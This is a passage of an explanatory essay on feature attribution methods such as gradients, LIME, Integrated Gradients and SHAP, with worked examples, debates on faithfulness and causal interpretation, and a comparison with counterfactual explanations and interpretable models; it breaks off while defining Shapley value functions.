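# Faithfulness and causal validity of feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME

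## What feature attribution methods compute, and what faithfulness means

Feature attribution methods give each input of a machine learning model a number for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, alerts in intensive care and cancer diagnosis among the applications. The numbers usually appear as a bar chart of features or a heatmap over an image. They may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match how the model produces its output. A large number also may not show that the feature causes anything, either inside the model or in the world the model describes.

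A model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number f(x). In a credit model, the features might be income, outstanding debt and number of accounts, and the output a predicted probability of default. In an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output is the score for one class, such as "dog"; each class has its own score and therefore its own attribution. An attribution is a second list of the same length, φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), where φᵢ is the credit or blame assigned to feature i. A small model of the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ needs no special attribution method, because the terms of the sum can be read directly. A deep network has no such terms, so its attribution has to come from a separate procedure run after training, and is therefore called a post-hoc explanation.

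*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives trust as the main reason for explaining a model's predictions. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a single diagnosis, and a developer has to decide whether to release the model at all. High accuracy on held-out data is not enough for the developer, because the model may rely on a leak that is also in that data. The paper cites a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the label in both the training and validation data. In its own example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words have nothing to do with either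 subject, so a reader can tell from the explanation that the classifier will fail on other text.

A rejected loan applicant wants attributions for recourse, meaning a change that would lead to a different decision. An auditor may use them to look for a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that happens to predict disease.

### The input gradient

The simplest method takes a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear image classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear overall, but in a small neighbourhood of a given image x a linear function approximates it, and the first-order Taylor expansion supplies the weights:

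f(z) ≈ f(x) + g₁(z₁ − x₁) + … + gₙ(zₙ − xₙ), where gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

The attribution to a pixel is the absolute value of its gᵢ, or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value among the pixel's colour channels. One backward pass through the network yields all the attributions. A large gradient means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but it does not determine the effect of a larger change. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which still teaches the method, more loosely describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

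*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example where the gradient method fails. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, even though x alone determines the output.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also puts a linear function in place of the model, but it fits that function to a spread of inputs and needs no access to the model's interior. The user first chooses pieces that a person can read: the words of a text, or contiguous patches of similar pixels in an image. A string of ones and zeros, z′, records which pieces a copy of the input keeps. LIME makes many such copies (5,000 in one of the paper's timings), deleting a random selection of words or greying out a random selection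 of patches, and runs the model on every copy z. Each copy then gets a weight for its closeness to the original,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Last comes an ordinary regression. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise, over all the copies, the sum of

π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ)]²

and it allows at most K of the coefficients to differ from zero, so that the explanation stays short. The surviving coefficients are the attributions.

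The user therefore chooses the pieces, what replaces a missing piece, the distance, σ and K. The copies are also random, so a second run can return somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of LIME's reliability, argues that users should not overlook this kind of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the colour is in every patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear function fits it well there. They proposed measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user alongside the explanation.

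### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flat slope by averaging gradients along a route. The route starts at a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, and runs in a straight line to x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

The attribution for feature i is the average slope with respect to that feature along the route, multiplied by the change in the feature. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. On the function above, with b = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and x changes by 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output.

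This repair requires someone to choose the baseline b. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. They argue that a baseline is needed because people ordinarily blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The choice of baseline can greatly change the attributions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½, but with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

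### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Let the players join one at a time, and pay each player the amount by which the total rises on arrival. A player who joins early may earn less or more than one who joins late, so average the payment over every possible order. If v(S) is what a group S can earn by itself, player i receives

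φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

For a model, the players are the features, and the value function v(S) must give the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Few models can run with half their inputs missing, so v(S) needs a definition that works around this. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, then approximated it by treating the features as independent. When features are correlated, the definition and the approximation lead to different attributions.

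Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. It covers every explanation that consists of a constant plus one term for each feature present, a class that includes LIME. For a given value function, only Shapley values satisfy all three of the theorem's properties. Local accuracy requires the terms to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a missing feature to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency.

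Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features form 2ⁿ groups. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, except for decision trees, whose structure permits a shortcut. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for models in general, is LIME's regression with different weights and no limit on the number of non-zero coefficients. A copy of the input that keeps s of the n features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of groups of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the fit must pass exactly through both. If the regression covers every group, its coefficients are the Shapley values, but in practice it covers only a sample.

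### One function, worked through

Two yes-or-no features are enough to show every step. Let f = 4a + 2ab, where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The case to explain is a = b = 1, where f = 6. The value function averages over whatever is unknown:

| Known features | Average output | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 × ½ + 2 × ¼ | 2.5 |
| a = 1 | 4 + 2 × ½ | 5 |
| b = 1 | 4 × ½ + 2 × ½ | 3 |
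| a = 1 and b = 1 | 4 + 2 | 6 |

The two features can be added in either order. If a is added first, it raises the average output from 2.5 to 5, a gain of 2.5, and b then adds 1. If b is added first, it adds 0.5, and a then adds 3. The attribution to a is the mean of 2.5 and 3, which is 2.75. The attribution to b is the mean of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. The two attributions sum to 3.5, the difference between the average output of 2.5 and the actual output of 6.

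The other methods give different numbers for the same prediction. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, we treat a and b as continuous. For LIME, we take "absent" to mean 0 and fit all four combinations of a and b.

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| LIME, σ close to zero | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
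| SHAP, baseline the average over all four inputs | 2.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

Every row is correct. The gradient measures slopes at the point itself, Integrated Gradients measures the change in output from (0, 0), and SHAP measures the change from an average case. With (0, 0) as its baseline, SHAP also returns 5 and 1, so the whole gap between 5 and 2.75 comes from the baseline here. On other functions, the two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, acknowledged that a preference for either result seems "somewhat subjective".

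### Completeness and linearity

The sums in the last column lead to a property that Integrated Gradients and SHAP share and the gradient lacks. An attribution method is complete if

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − (the average of f over the baseline)

for every model, input and baseline. With a single baseline input the average is just f(b). The 6 in the Integrated Gradients row is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), and the 3.5 in the SHAP row is 6 − 2.5. The gradient's 8 is no difference between two outputs. LIME's 6 looks complete, but the fitted line in that row passes through 5.5 at the point it is meant to explain, where the model's output is 6.

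Completeness gives the units of an attribution their meaning. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it is the basis for both the size and the sign of an attribution, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each attribution as a contribution to one portion of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when someone uses the model's score as a quantity, such as an insurer setting a premium, and less when the score only determines the top label.

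Linearity means that if f = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, then the attributions for f are c₁ times those for f₁ plus c₂ times those for f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives the example of an ensemble whose members vote, where a feature's credit in the ensemble should be the weighted sum of its credit in the members. SHAP satisfies linearity in the worked example. For 4a alone, it gives a an attribution of 2 and b an attribution of 0. For 2ab, it gives each of them 0.75. The sums are 2.75 for a and 0.75 for b, the same as for the full model. b's attribution comes entirely from the interaction, whose credit is split equally between a and b.

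Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower form of linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. They prove that a complete and linear method can do no better than guessing when used to answer some simple questions about a flexible model.

### Local and global importance

The attributions so far are local, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global attribution describes the model over a whole population. The usual way to get one from local attributions is to average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many cases. In the example, feature a has SHAP values of 2.75, 2.25, −2.75 and −2.25 across the four possible inputs, so its global importance is 2.5. Feature b has values of 0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, so its global importance is 0.5. Averaging the signed values would give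 zero for both features.

Another global measure, SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the model's prediction error, so a feature scores higher the more it improves the model's accuracy. The two measures differ when a feature changes predictions a great deal without improving any of them. Neither measure supports a conclusion about a particular person because, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted, a feature that is important globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa.

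### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier was faithful but implausible. "Posting" is an absurd reason to call a text atheist, but the explanation was useful because the model really did rely on that word.

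Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation. They argue that labels people supply in advance cannot show this either. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to draw boxes around objects in photographs, with some success. Their error was 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for the task. This is evidence that the maps tend to fall on the object, where a person would expect them to. But if a classifier recognised a butterfly partly by the leaf beneath it, a faithful map would also cover the leaf.

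Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning.

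Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness, only working assumptions that researchers rarely state. One is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Another is that similar inputs with similar outputs call for similar explanations. Heatmaps depend on a third, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. The term 2ab violates this assumption because the effect of a depends on b. The first assumption fits poorly with the usual meaning of "reasoning", since models can reach the same predictions in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions, however differently they are built, and Integrated Gradients meets this requirement. Any such method would give the same attributions to a program that computes 4a + 2ab by multiplication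 and one that looks the answer up in a four-row table. These attributions can be faithful to a model's input-output behaviour, but they carry no information about the mechanism that produces it.

Even faithfulness to a model's behaviour depends on the comparison being made. In the worked example, the input a = 0, b = 1 gives an output of 0, which stays 0 if b changes. SHAP still assigns b +0.25, because b = 1 raises the average output when a is unknown. That number is exact as an account of how this output differs from the average, but wrong as an account of what b does at this input. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of input instead of collecting single counterexamples. This is reasonable, but any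 such measure still has to state which comparison it uses.

### Three questions about one number

Readers of an attribution tend to run together three questions: what the model does with its inputs, what causes the outcome in the world, and what a person could change. Causal vocabulary keeps them apart, and two variables suffice to introduce it. Let F be 1 if a patient has flu and 0 otherwise, and let T be the patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. A structural causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes:

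F = U₁
T = 37 + 2F + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything outside the model, such as exposure to the virus and ordinary variation between bodies. The equals signs represent causation in one direction only, so flu raises temperature but temperature has no effect on flu.

An intervention, written do(T = 37), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for T with T = 37 and leaves the equation for F unchanged. A patient observed to have a temperature of 37 probably has no flu, but cooling a patient to 37 in an ice bath does not change the probability that they have flu. A counterfactual concerns one particular case. If a patient has flu and a temperature of 39.3, the second equation gives U₂ = 0.3. Keeping that value and setting F to 0 gives 37.3, the temperature this patient would have had without flu.

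If a classifier predicts flu from temperature alone, every attribution method will attribute the prediction entirely to temperature. That correctly describes the classifier, since changing the input from 39.3 to 37 lowers the output, but it is not evidence that temperature causes flu. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this precise by separating the true feature, a fact about the patient, from the input, a number in the computer. Inputs cause outputs regardless of the causal relations among the true features, so an investigator can intervene on the inputs without a theory of influenza. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon crucial and easy to overlook.

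Which of these matters to a reader depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank's customers, who need to know how the bank's particular model works, with cancer biologists, who train a model on gene activity only to learn which genes affect the response to a drug. The biologists would accept any other model that predicts as well. But inferring causes in the cell from correlations in the data requires assumptions that no attribution formula contains.

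The applicant's question about what to change draws on both of the other questions. The bank's decision follows the model's output, so changing an input changes the decision, even where the feature has no effect on the applicant's ability to repay. But the applicant can change the inputs only by changing their actual circumstances. Nobody can lower their age, and someone who pays off a debt out of savings changes two features at once.

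The size of a feature's attribution is a poor guide to what would happen if that feature changed. At a = b = 1 in the worked example, setting b to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 4, a drop of 2, but SHAP gave b only 0.75. If the bank approves every applicant who scores at least 5, b = 1 is what *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) calls a but-for cause of the approval, because the applicant would have been rejected without it. The same is true of a = 1, and neither is sufficient by itself. If the bank lowers the threshold to 4, a = 1 becomes sufficient and b no longer affects the decision for this applicant. The attributions to the score are 2.75 for a and 0.75 for b under either rule.

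## Whether a list of weighted features explains a decision

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining an event means showing what would have made a difference to it. As in an experiment, X is a cause of Y if Y changes when X is changed from outside and everything else is held fixed. Buijsman (2022) applies this kind of account to explainable AI (XAI) in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*. An explanation of an output is then a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. An applicant who has an explanation of a loan refusal should be able to work out at least some of the changes that would have led to approval.

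A common criticism of feature attribution is that a list of feature weights does not explain a decision by itself, even if the weights are correct. This follows if explaining a decision means showing what would have changed it, and if models that respond differently to the same change can have the same list.

### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose one bank approves applicants who have both feature a and feature b, and another approves applicants who have either. An output of 1 means approval.

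| Input | "a and b" | "a or b" |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one bank approves a loan if the applicant has features a and b, and another if the applicant has a or b. Take an applicant with both features and a baseline with neither. If we add the features to the baseline one at a time, the second one added raises the output from 0 to 1 under the "and" rule, and the first one does under the "or" rule. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so every Shapley value is 0.5 under both rules. Yet if the applicant lost b, only the first bank would withdraw its approval. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 0.5 under both rules if we write them as ab and a + b − ab, and so does LIME if it weights all four combinations of the features equally.

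The plain gradient does separate the rules. It gives each feature 1 under "a and b" and 0 under "a or b", because it measures the effect of small changes at the applicant's own position. LIME with a very narrow width gives the same values. But both methods also give two zeros for a bank that approves everybody, so a reader who sees the zeros cannot tell whether the features are irrelevant or whether either one alone is enough for approval.

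Changing the baseline helps only in part. With the average over all four inputs as the baseline, SHAP gives each feature 0.375 for "a and b" and 0.125 for "a or b", but other pairs of models then get the same SHAP values. At a = b = 1, the functions 4a + 2ab and 5.5a + 1.5b − 1 both have an output of 6 and SHAP values of 2.75 for a and 0.75 for b. Their averages are also the same, 2.5. Setting b to 0 lowers the first function's output to 4 and the second's to 4.5, so with a cut-off of 4.25 only the first decision changes. Some such overlap is unavoidable, since a Shapley calculation for n features reduces 2ⁿ values to n numbers.

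Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that faithfulness is not enough, because an explanation can be correct yet too coarse to give any insight. They criticize the field for developing methods before deciding what an explanation is for. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, only 11% formally defined the goal. This figure is approximate, because the researchers used a language model to review the papers, and its answers matched theirs in 88% of 25 spot checks.

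### What people ask when they ask why

Woodward's account concerns what an explanation must contain. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications to find what people want from one. It reports that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected, and that they often leave the alternative unstated. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain both equally well.

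A contrastive question can have a very short answer. If a program labels a picture "beetle" and the user expected "spider", the answer can mention just the animal's six legs and leave out its eyes and wings. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) concludes that an explainer needs to know only the causes that bear on the contrast, not all the causes of the decision.

Miller also found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause. They select one or two causes from very many, and known biases affect the choice. LIME also produces a short list by limiting the number of features, but its regression selects those that best fit the model's behaviour near the input, regardless of which alternative the user had in mind. Because people select causes this way, Miller distinguishes causal attribution from causal explanation. Showing a lay user a correct chain of causes is attribution,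 and the user still has to construct the explanation.

Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to one another. Miller extends it to machines by arguing that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. He also cites some direct support from user studies of context-aware applications, in which Lim and Dey found that "Why not ...?" was a common question. Philosophers disagree about how widely the claim applies. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some questions come from plain curiosity and have no hidden alternative. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special theory. Either view can easily accommodate a refused applicant's question, since the alternative is obviously approval.

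Miller also points out that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation. Such an explanation would be more plausible but less faithful.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank computes a credit score as 500 plus 2 points for every $1,000 of income. It subtracts 60 points if the applicant owes more than $10,000 and earns less than $40,000. It lends to anyone who scores at least 560. An applicant who earns $35,000 and owes $12,000 scores 500 + 70 − 60 = 510, so the bank refuses the loan.

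The baseline is a customer who earns $50,000, owes $5,000 and scores 600. If the income changes first, the score falls by 30, then by another 60 when the debt changes. If the debt changes first, the score stays at 600, then falls by 90 when the income changes. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −60 for income and −30 for debt.

The ranking puts income first, at twice the weight of debt. Yet the applicant could get the loan by paying off $2,000 of debt, which would cancel the penalty and raise the score to 570. A $4,000 raise would add only 8 points, while a $5,000 raise would bring the score to 580. If the bank moved its cut-off to 575, the $5,000 raise would still be enough but paying off the debt would not. The attributions to the score would stay the same.

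The ranking also doesn't show the interaction between high debt and low income. The 60-point penalty applies only when an applicant has both, but the Shapley formula assigns half of it to each. The applicant sees what look like two separate problems, even though correcting either one would remove the whole penalty.

It may also be unclear what a feature measures. "Debt" might be today's balance or the total credit limit, and it might or might not include a mortgage. The $2,000 repayment helps only if it reduces what the bank's column measures. No attribution method supplies this information, because they all work on the numbers in the column.

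The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose the applicant has a colleague who earns the same $35,000 but owes $8,000, scores 570 and gets the loan. With the colleague as the baseline, income receives 0 and debt receives −60. Both lists are correct, but only this one explains why the applicant was refused and the colleague was not. Defenders of attribution can reasonably reply to Miller that someone who knows which comparison the applicant has in mind can choose the baseline to match. But people often leave the comparison unspoken, which makes it hard to identify. Even with a well-chosen baseline, the list does not show that the penalty starts at $10,000.

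### Explainable AI as causal inquiry

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that such disputes persist because the field has neglected an existing ground truth, the causal model of the system in question. He sorts the aims of explainable AI into three pairs of questions and assigns each pair to one kind of causal query.

| Question | About | Kind of query |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Data | Observational |
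| What underlying factors generate the data? | Data | Observational |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Model | Interventional |
| How do its internal mechanisms work? | Model | Interventional |
| Why did the model make this decision for this input? | Decision | Counterfactual |
| Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Decision | Counterfactual |

LIME and SHAP belong to the third question. Karimi defines an answer to any of the six questions as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. He states in his sufficiency theorem that anyone with full access to the true causal model can answer all six questions, provided the model has no cycles, no unmeasured common causes and well-defined outside factors. In his necessity theorem, he states that a model that differs from the true one, in even one equation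 or in the probabilities of its outside factors, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

Both theorems follow largely from defining a correct answer as whatever the true model predicts. Under that definition, the true model's answers are automatically correct. The rest of the sufficiency theorem is a standard result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a structural causal model determines the distribution of the data, the effect of every intervention and the answer to every counterfactual. The necessity theorem needs one more assumption, that any two different models in the class under study disagree on at least one of the six questions. Any rival to the true model must then answer at least one question differently, and that answer is wrong by definition.

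That assumption does not hold for all causal models. Let U be the result, 0 or 1, of a fair coin toss that nobody sees. The equations Y = U and Y = 1 − U differ only in how they label the faces of the coin, so they make the same predictions about observations of Y and about the effects of any intervention.

Karimi expects the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem, which researchers rarely have but always try to approximate. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Bayes optimal classifier is judged best by its error rate, a standard people accept for other reasons, while Karimi's theorems use the causal model itself as the standard. Someone who thinks an explanation is whatever gives its audience understanding will reject his definition and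 find no reason in the theorems to accept it.

The proofs also don't clearly separate the model from the world. On the third question, Karimi warns that data on inputs and outputs may mislead because of hidden common causes or reversed causation. That is true of data about patients or borrowers, but not of a model's inputs, which an investigator can set directly. Karimi makes this distinction elsewhere, saying that questions about bias in the environment need a causal model of the world, while questions about a network's weights need a causal model of the network.

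His more practical claims do not depend on the theorems. He advises researchers to ask what a user wants to do before deciding how much causal knowledge an explanation requires, and he accepts that feature importances and saliency maps may be enough to spot patterns, biases or anomalies. He also concedes that a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help anyone until somebody translated it into concepts people use. This is close to Miller's view, and it limits the sufficiency theorem, because the true model may contain every correct answer without being an explanation a person can follow.

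### Attributions as causal facts about the model

Critics sometimes dismiss attributions as mere correlations, and this is a mistake. Every entry in the "and/or" table comes from setting the inputs and running the model. Each difference between two entries is the effect of an intervention on the model, and a Shapley value with a single baseline input is an average of such effects. Some researchers, as Karimi notes, read attributions as estimates of causal effects in individual cases. If b has a Shapley value other than zero, then changing b must change the output for at least one setting of the other features. By Woodward's test b is a cause of the output in that setting. (The matter is less simple for value functions that fill in unknown features from correlated ones, or from a causal graph, as causal Shapley values do.)

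A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when removing it would change the decision. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have exactly one of two features, a and b, and refuses an applicant who has both. Starting from neither feature, adding the first raises the output by 1 and adding the second lowers it by 1, in either order. Each feature's average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is therefore zero. But removing either feature would turn the refusal into an approval.

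An attribution gives causal information about the model, but it averages over several interventions, while the applicant wants to know about one in particular. Some of the interventions may also be irrelevant to any real case. Karimi objects that LIME changes features independently and so creates off-distribution inputs, on which the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. LIME's coefficients still describe how the model responds to changes, but some of those changes would produce an impossible applicant or photograph.

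### Whether a simplified account can give understanding

A harsher objection is that LIME and similar methods only produce rationalisations. They use a second, simpler model that works differently from the original and does not always agree with it. In 2021, Babic and colleagues called the benefit of such explanations "fool's gold" because users wrongly think they understand the original model.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts about the simpler model but denies that they rule out understanding. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not interact, and a more accurate equation is available, but students still learn something real about gases from it. A game theory model helps to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, even though it assumes asexual reproduction and an infinite population. Philosophers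 of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

Fleisher argues that LIME idealises in the same way. Its linear equation is simple enough to follow. It gives most features a weight of exactly zero, which marks them as making no important difference, and it directs attention to the causal patterns that interest the user. In his example, from the paper that introduced LIME, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies, and LIME's explanation left the snow in the background visible. The network did not compute its answer with the linear equation, but a developer who saw the explanation would learn that the classifier would fail on a wolf without snow.

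This defeats the claim that a simplified model can never explain, but it does not show that a given attribution succeeds, and Fleisher makes his claim only for cases where the method works well. On his account, a person understands a decision if they accept an explanation of it and can exploit and manipulate the causal information it contains. He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary. The developer in the wolf example meets this condition, because the explanation supports a correct prediction about new photographs. A reader who has only the two values of 0.5 for "a and b" or "a or b" does not meet it, because they cannot predict what happens when b changes. Any understanding they have must come from another source.

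Marking features as unimportant can also mislead. Under the rule "a or b", a very narrow LIME fit gives both features zero weight. Fleisher's suggested reading would take the zeros to mean that neither feature makes an important difference, but losing both would reverse the decision. The ideal gas law has well-understood limits, so its users know when to stop relying on it. LIME's measure of fit gives its users some help in judging when to rely on an explanation, but not in this case, because a flat line fits the rule almost perfectly near the applicant.

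*SIDEs* (2024) examines which simplifications count as idealisations and proposes a framework for telling successful idealisations from deceptive ones. Its qualitative analysis found failures in leading feature importance methods and in counterfactual explanations, the most popular alternative. The paper suggests remedies for both and does not reject either, but it places the burden of proof on whoever offers a particular simplification.

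### Whether counterfactual explanations do better

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. The applicant receives a statement such as "If you had owed $10,000, the bank would have approved the loan" instead of a weight for every feature. This meets Woodward's demand and includes a threshold that the ranking left out. It also distinguishes the two rules, because losing one feature is enough to reverse the decision under "a and b", but not under "a or b", where both must be lost.

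But such a method usually reports only the smallest changes that would reverse the decision, so it can omit genuine causes. In the loan example, a $2,000 change in debt is smaller than a $5,000 change in income, so the applicant may never learn that a raise would also have worked. The causes listed also depend on who defines "smallest". A bank could choose a distance measure that counts any change to a protected characteristic as very large, which would keep that characteristic off the list even if changing it alone would have reversed the refusal. The easiest change may be enough for an applicant who only wants the loan, but one who wants to contest the decision needs to know about every cause.

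*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that counterfactual cases need a causal equation to support them. For the loan, that equation is the scoring formula, which lets the applicant work out what a $3,000 raise would do, or what would happen to someone else. A single counterfactual case answers only one such question, whereas the equation is the kind of generalisation that Buijsman requires.

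Even the scoring formula describes only how the bank makes its decision. Karimi points out that a person who follows advice to get a degree will also be older and may earn a different salary, so the advice can mislead even if it is correct about the model. Predicting the new decision requires knowing how education, age and salary affect one another in the real world. Using counterfactuals instead of attributions does not remove the need for that knowledge.

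### Models that people can read directly

If the applicant needs the equation, the bank could use one that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, describe these as models whose logic the designer states explicitly and keeps simple enough for a person to follow. The loan formula above is one such model. An applicant who has it can find the thresholds, see the interaction and compare any two customers without relying on an attribution method that might be unfaithful, although the bank would still have to say what it counts as debt.

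In Fleisher's summary, Rudin answers the usual objection that readable models predict less well by arguing that for many uses a decision tree or a linear regression is about as accurate as a deep network. Fleisher accepts this where it is true, but adds that many developers see a large advantage for deep networks in image recognition, game playing and translation, and that post-hoc methods are meant for those cases. No explanation can be perfect in those cases, because a readable model that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary.

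Rudin and her co-authors concede part of the objection in a 2026 paper. They prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but accept that large language models have no known interpretable design and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them. Her argument is therefore strongest for decisions that rest on a modest number of named features, such as income and debt. A bank that offers its applicants a SHAP ranking should first be able to show that its black box predicts better than a formula short enough to include in the refusal letter.

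## Shapley values under correlated features and causal structure

Two people can correctly calculate Shapley values for the same prediction of the same model and still get different numbers if they use different value functions v(S). Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because it takes the value function as given and does not determine which one to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several methods that all use Shapley's formula but treat missing features differently. They conclude that, because the results differ so much, the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as a reason to prefer any one method.

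The worked examples so far used independent features, for which the most common value functions agree. These functions give different values when features are correlated, as income and education are, or when one feature causes another.

### Three value functions

Here x is the case to explain, and X is a case drawn at random from the population. The known features have values xₛ in x and Xₛ in X, and Xᵣ is the remaining features of X. E stands for an average.

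The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

It averages the model's output over the cases that share the known values. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

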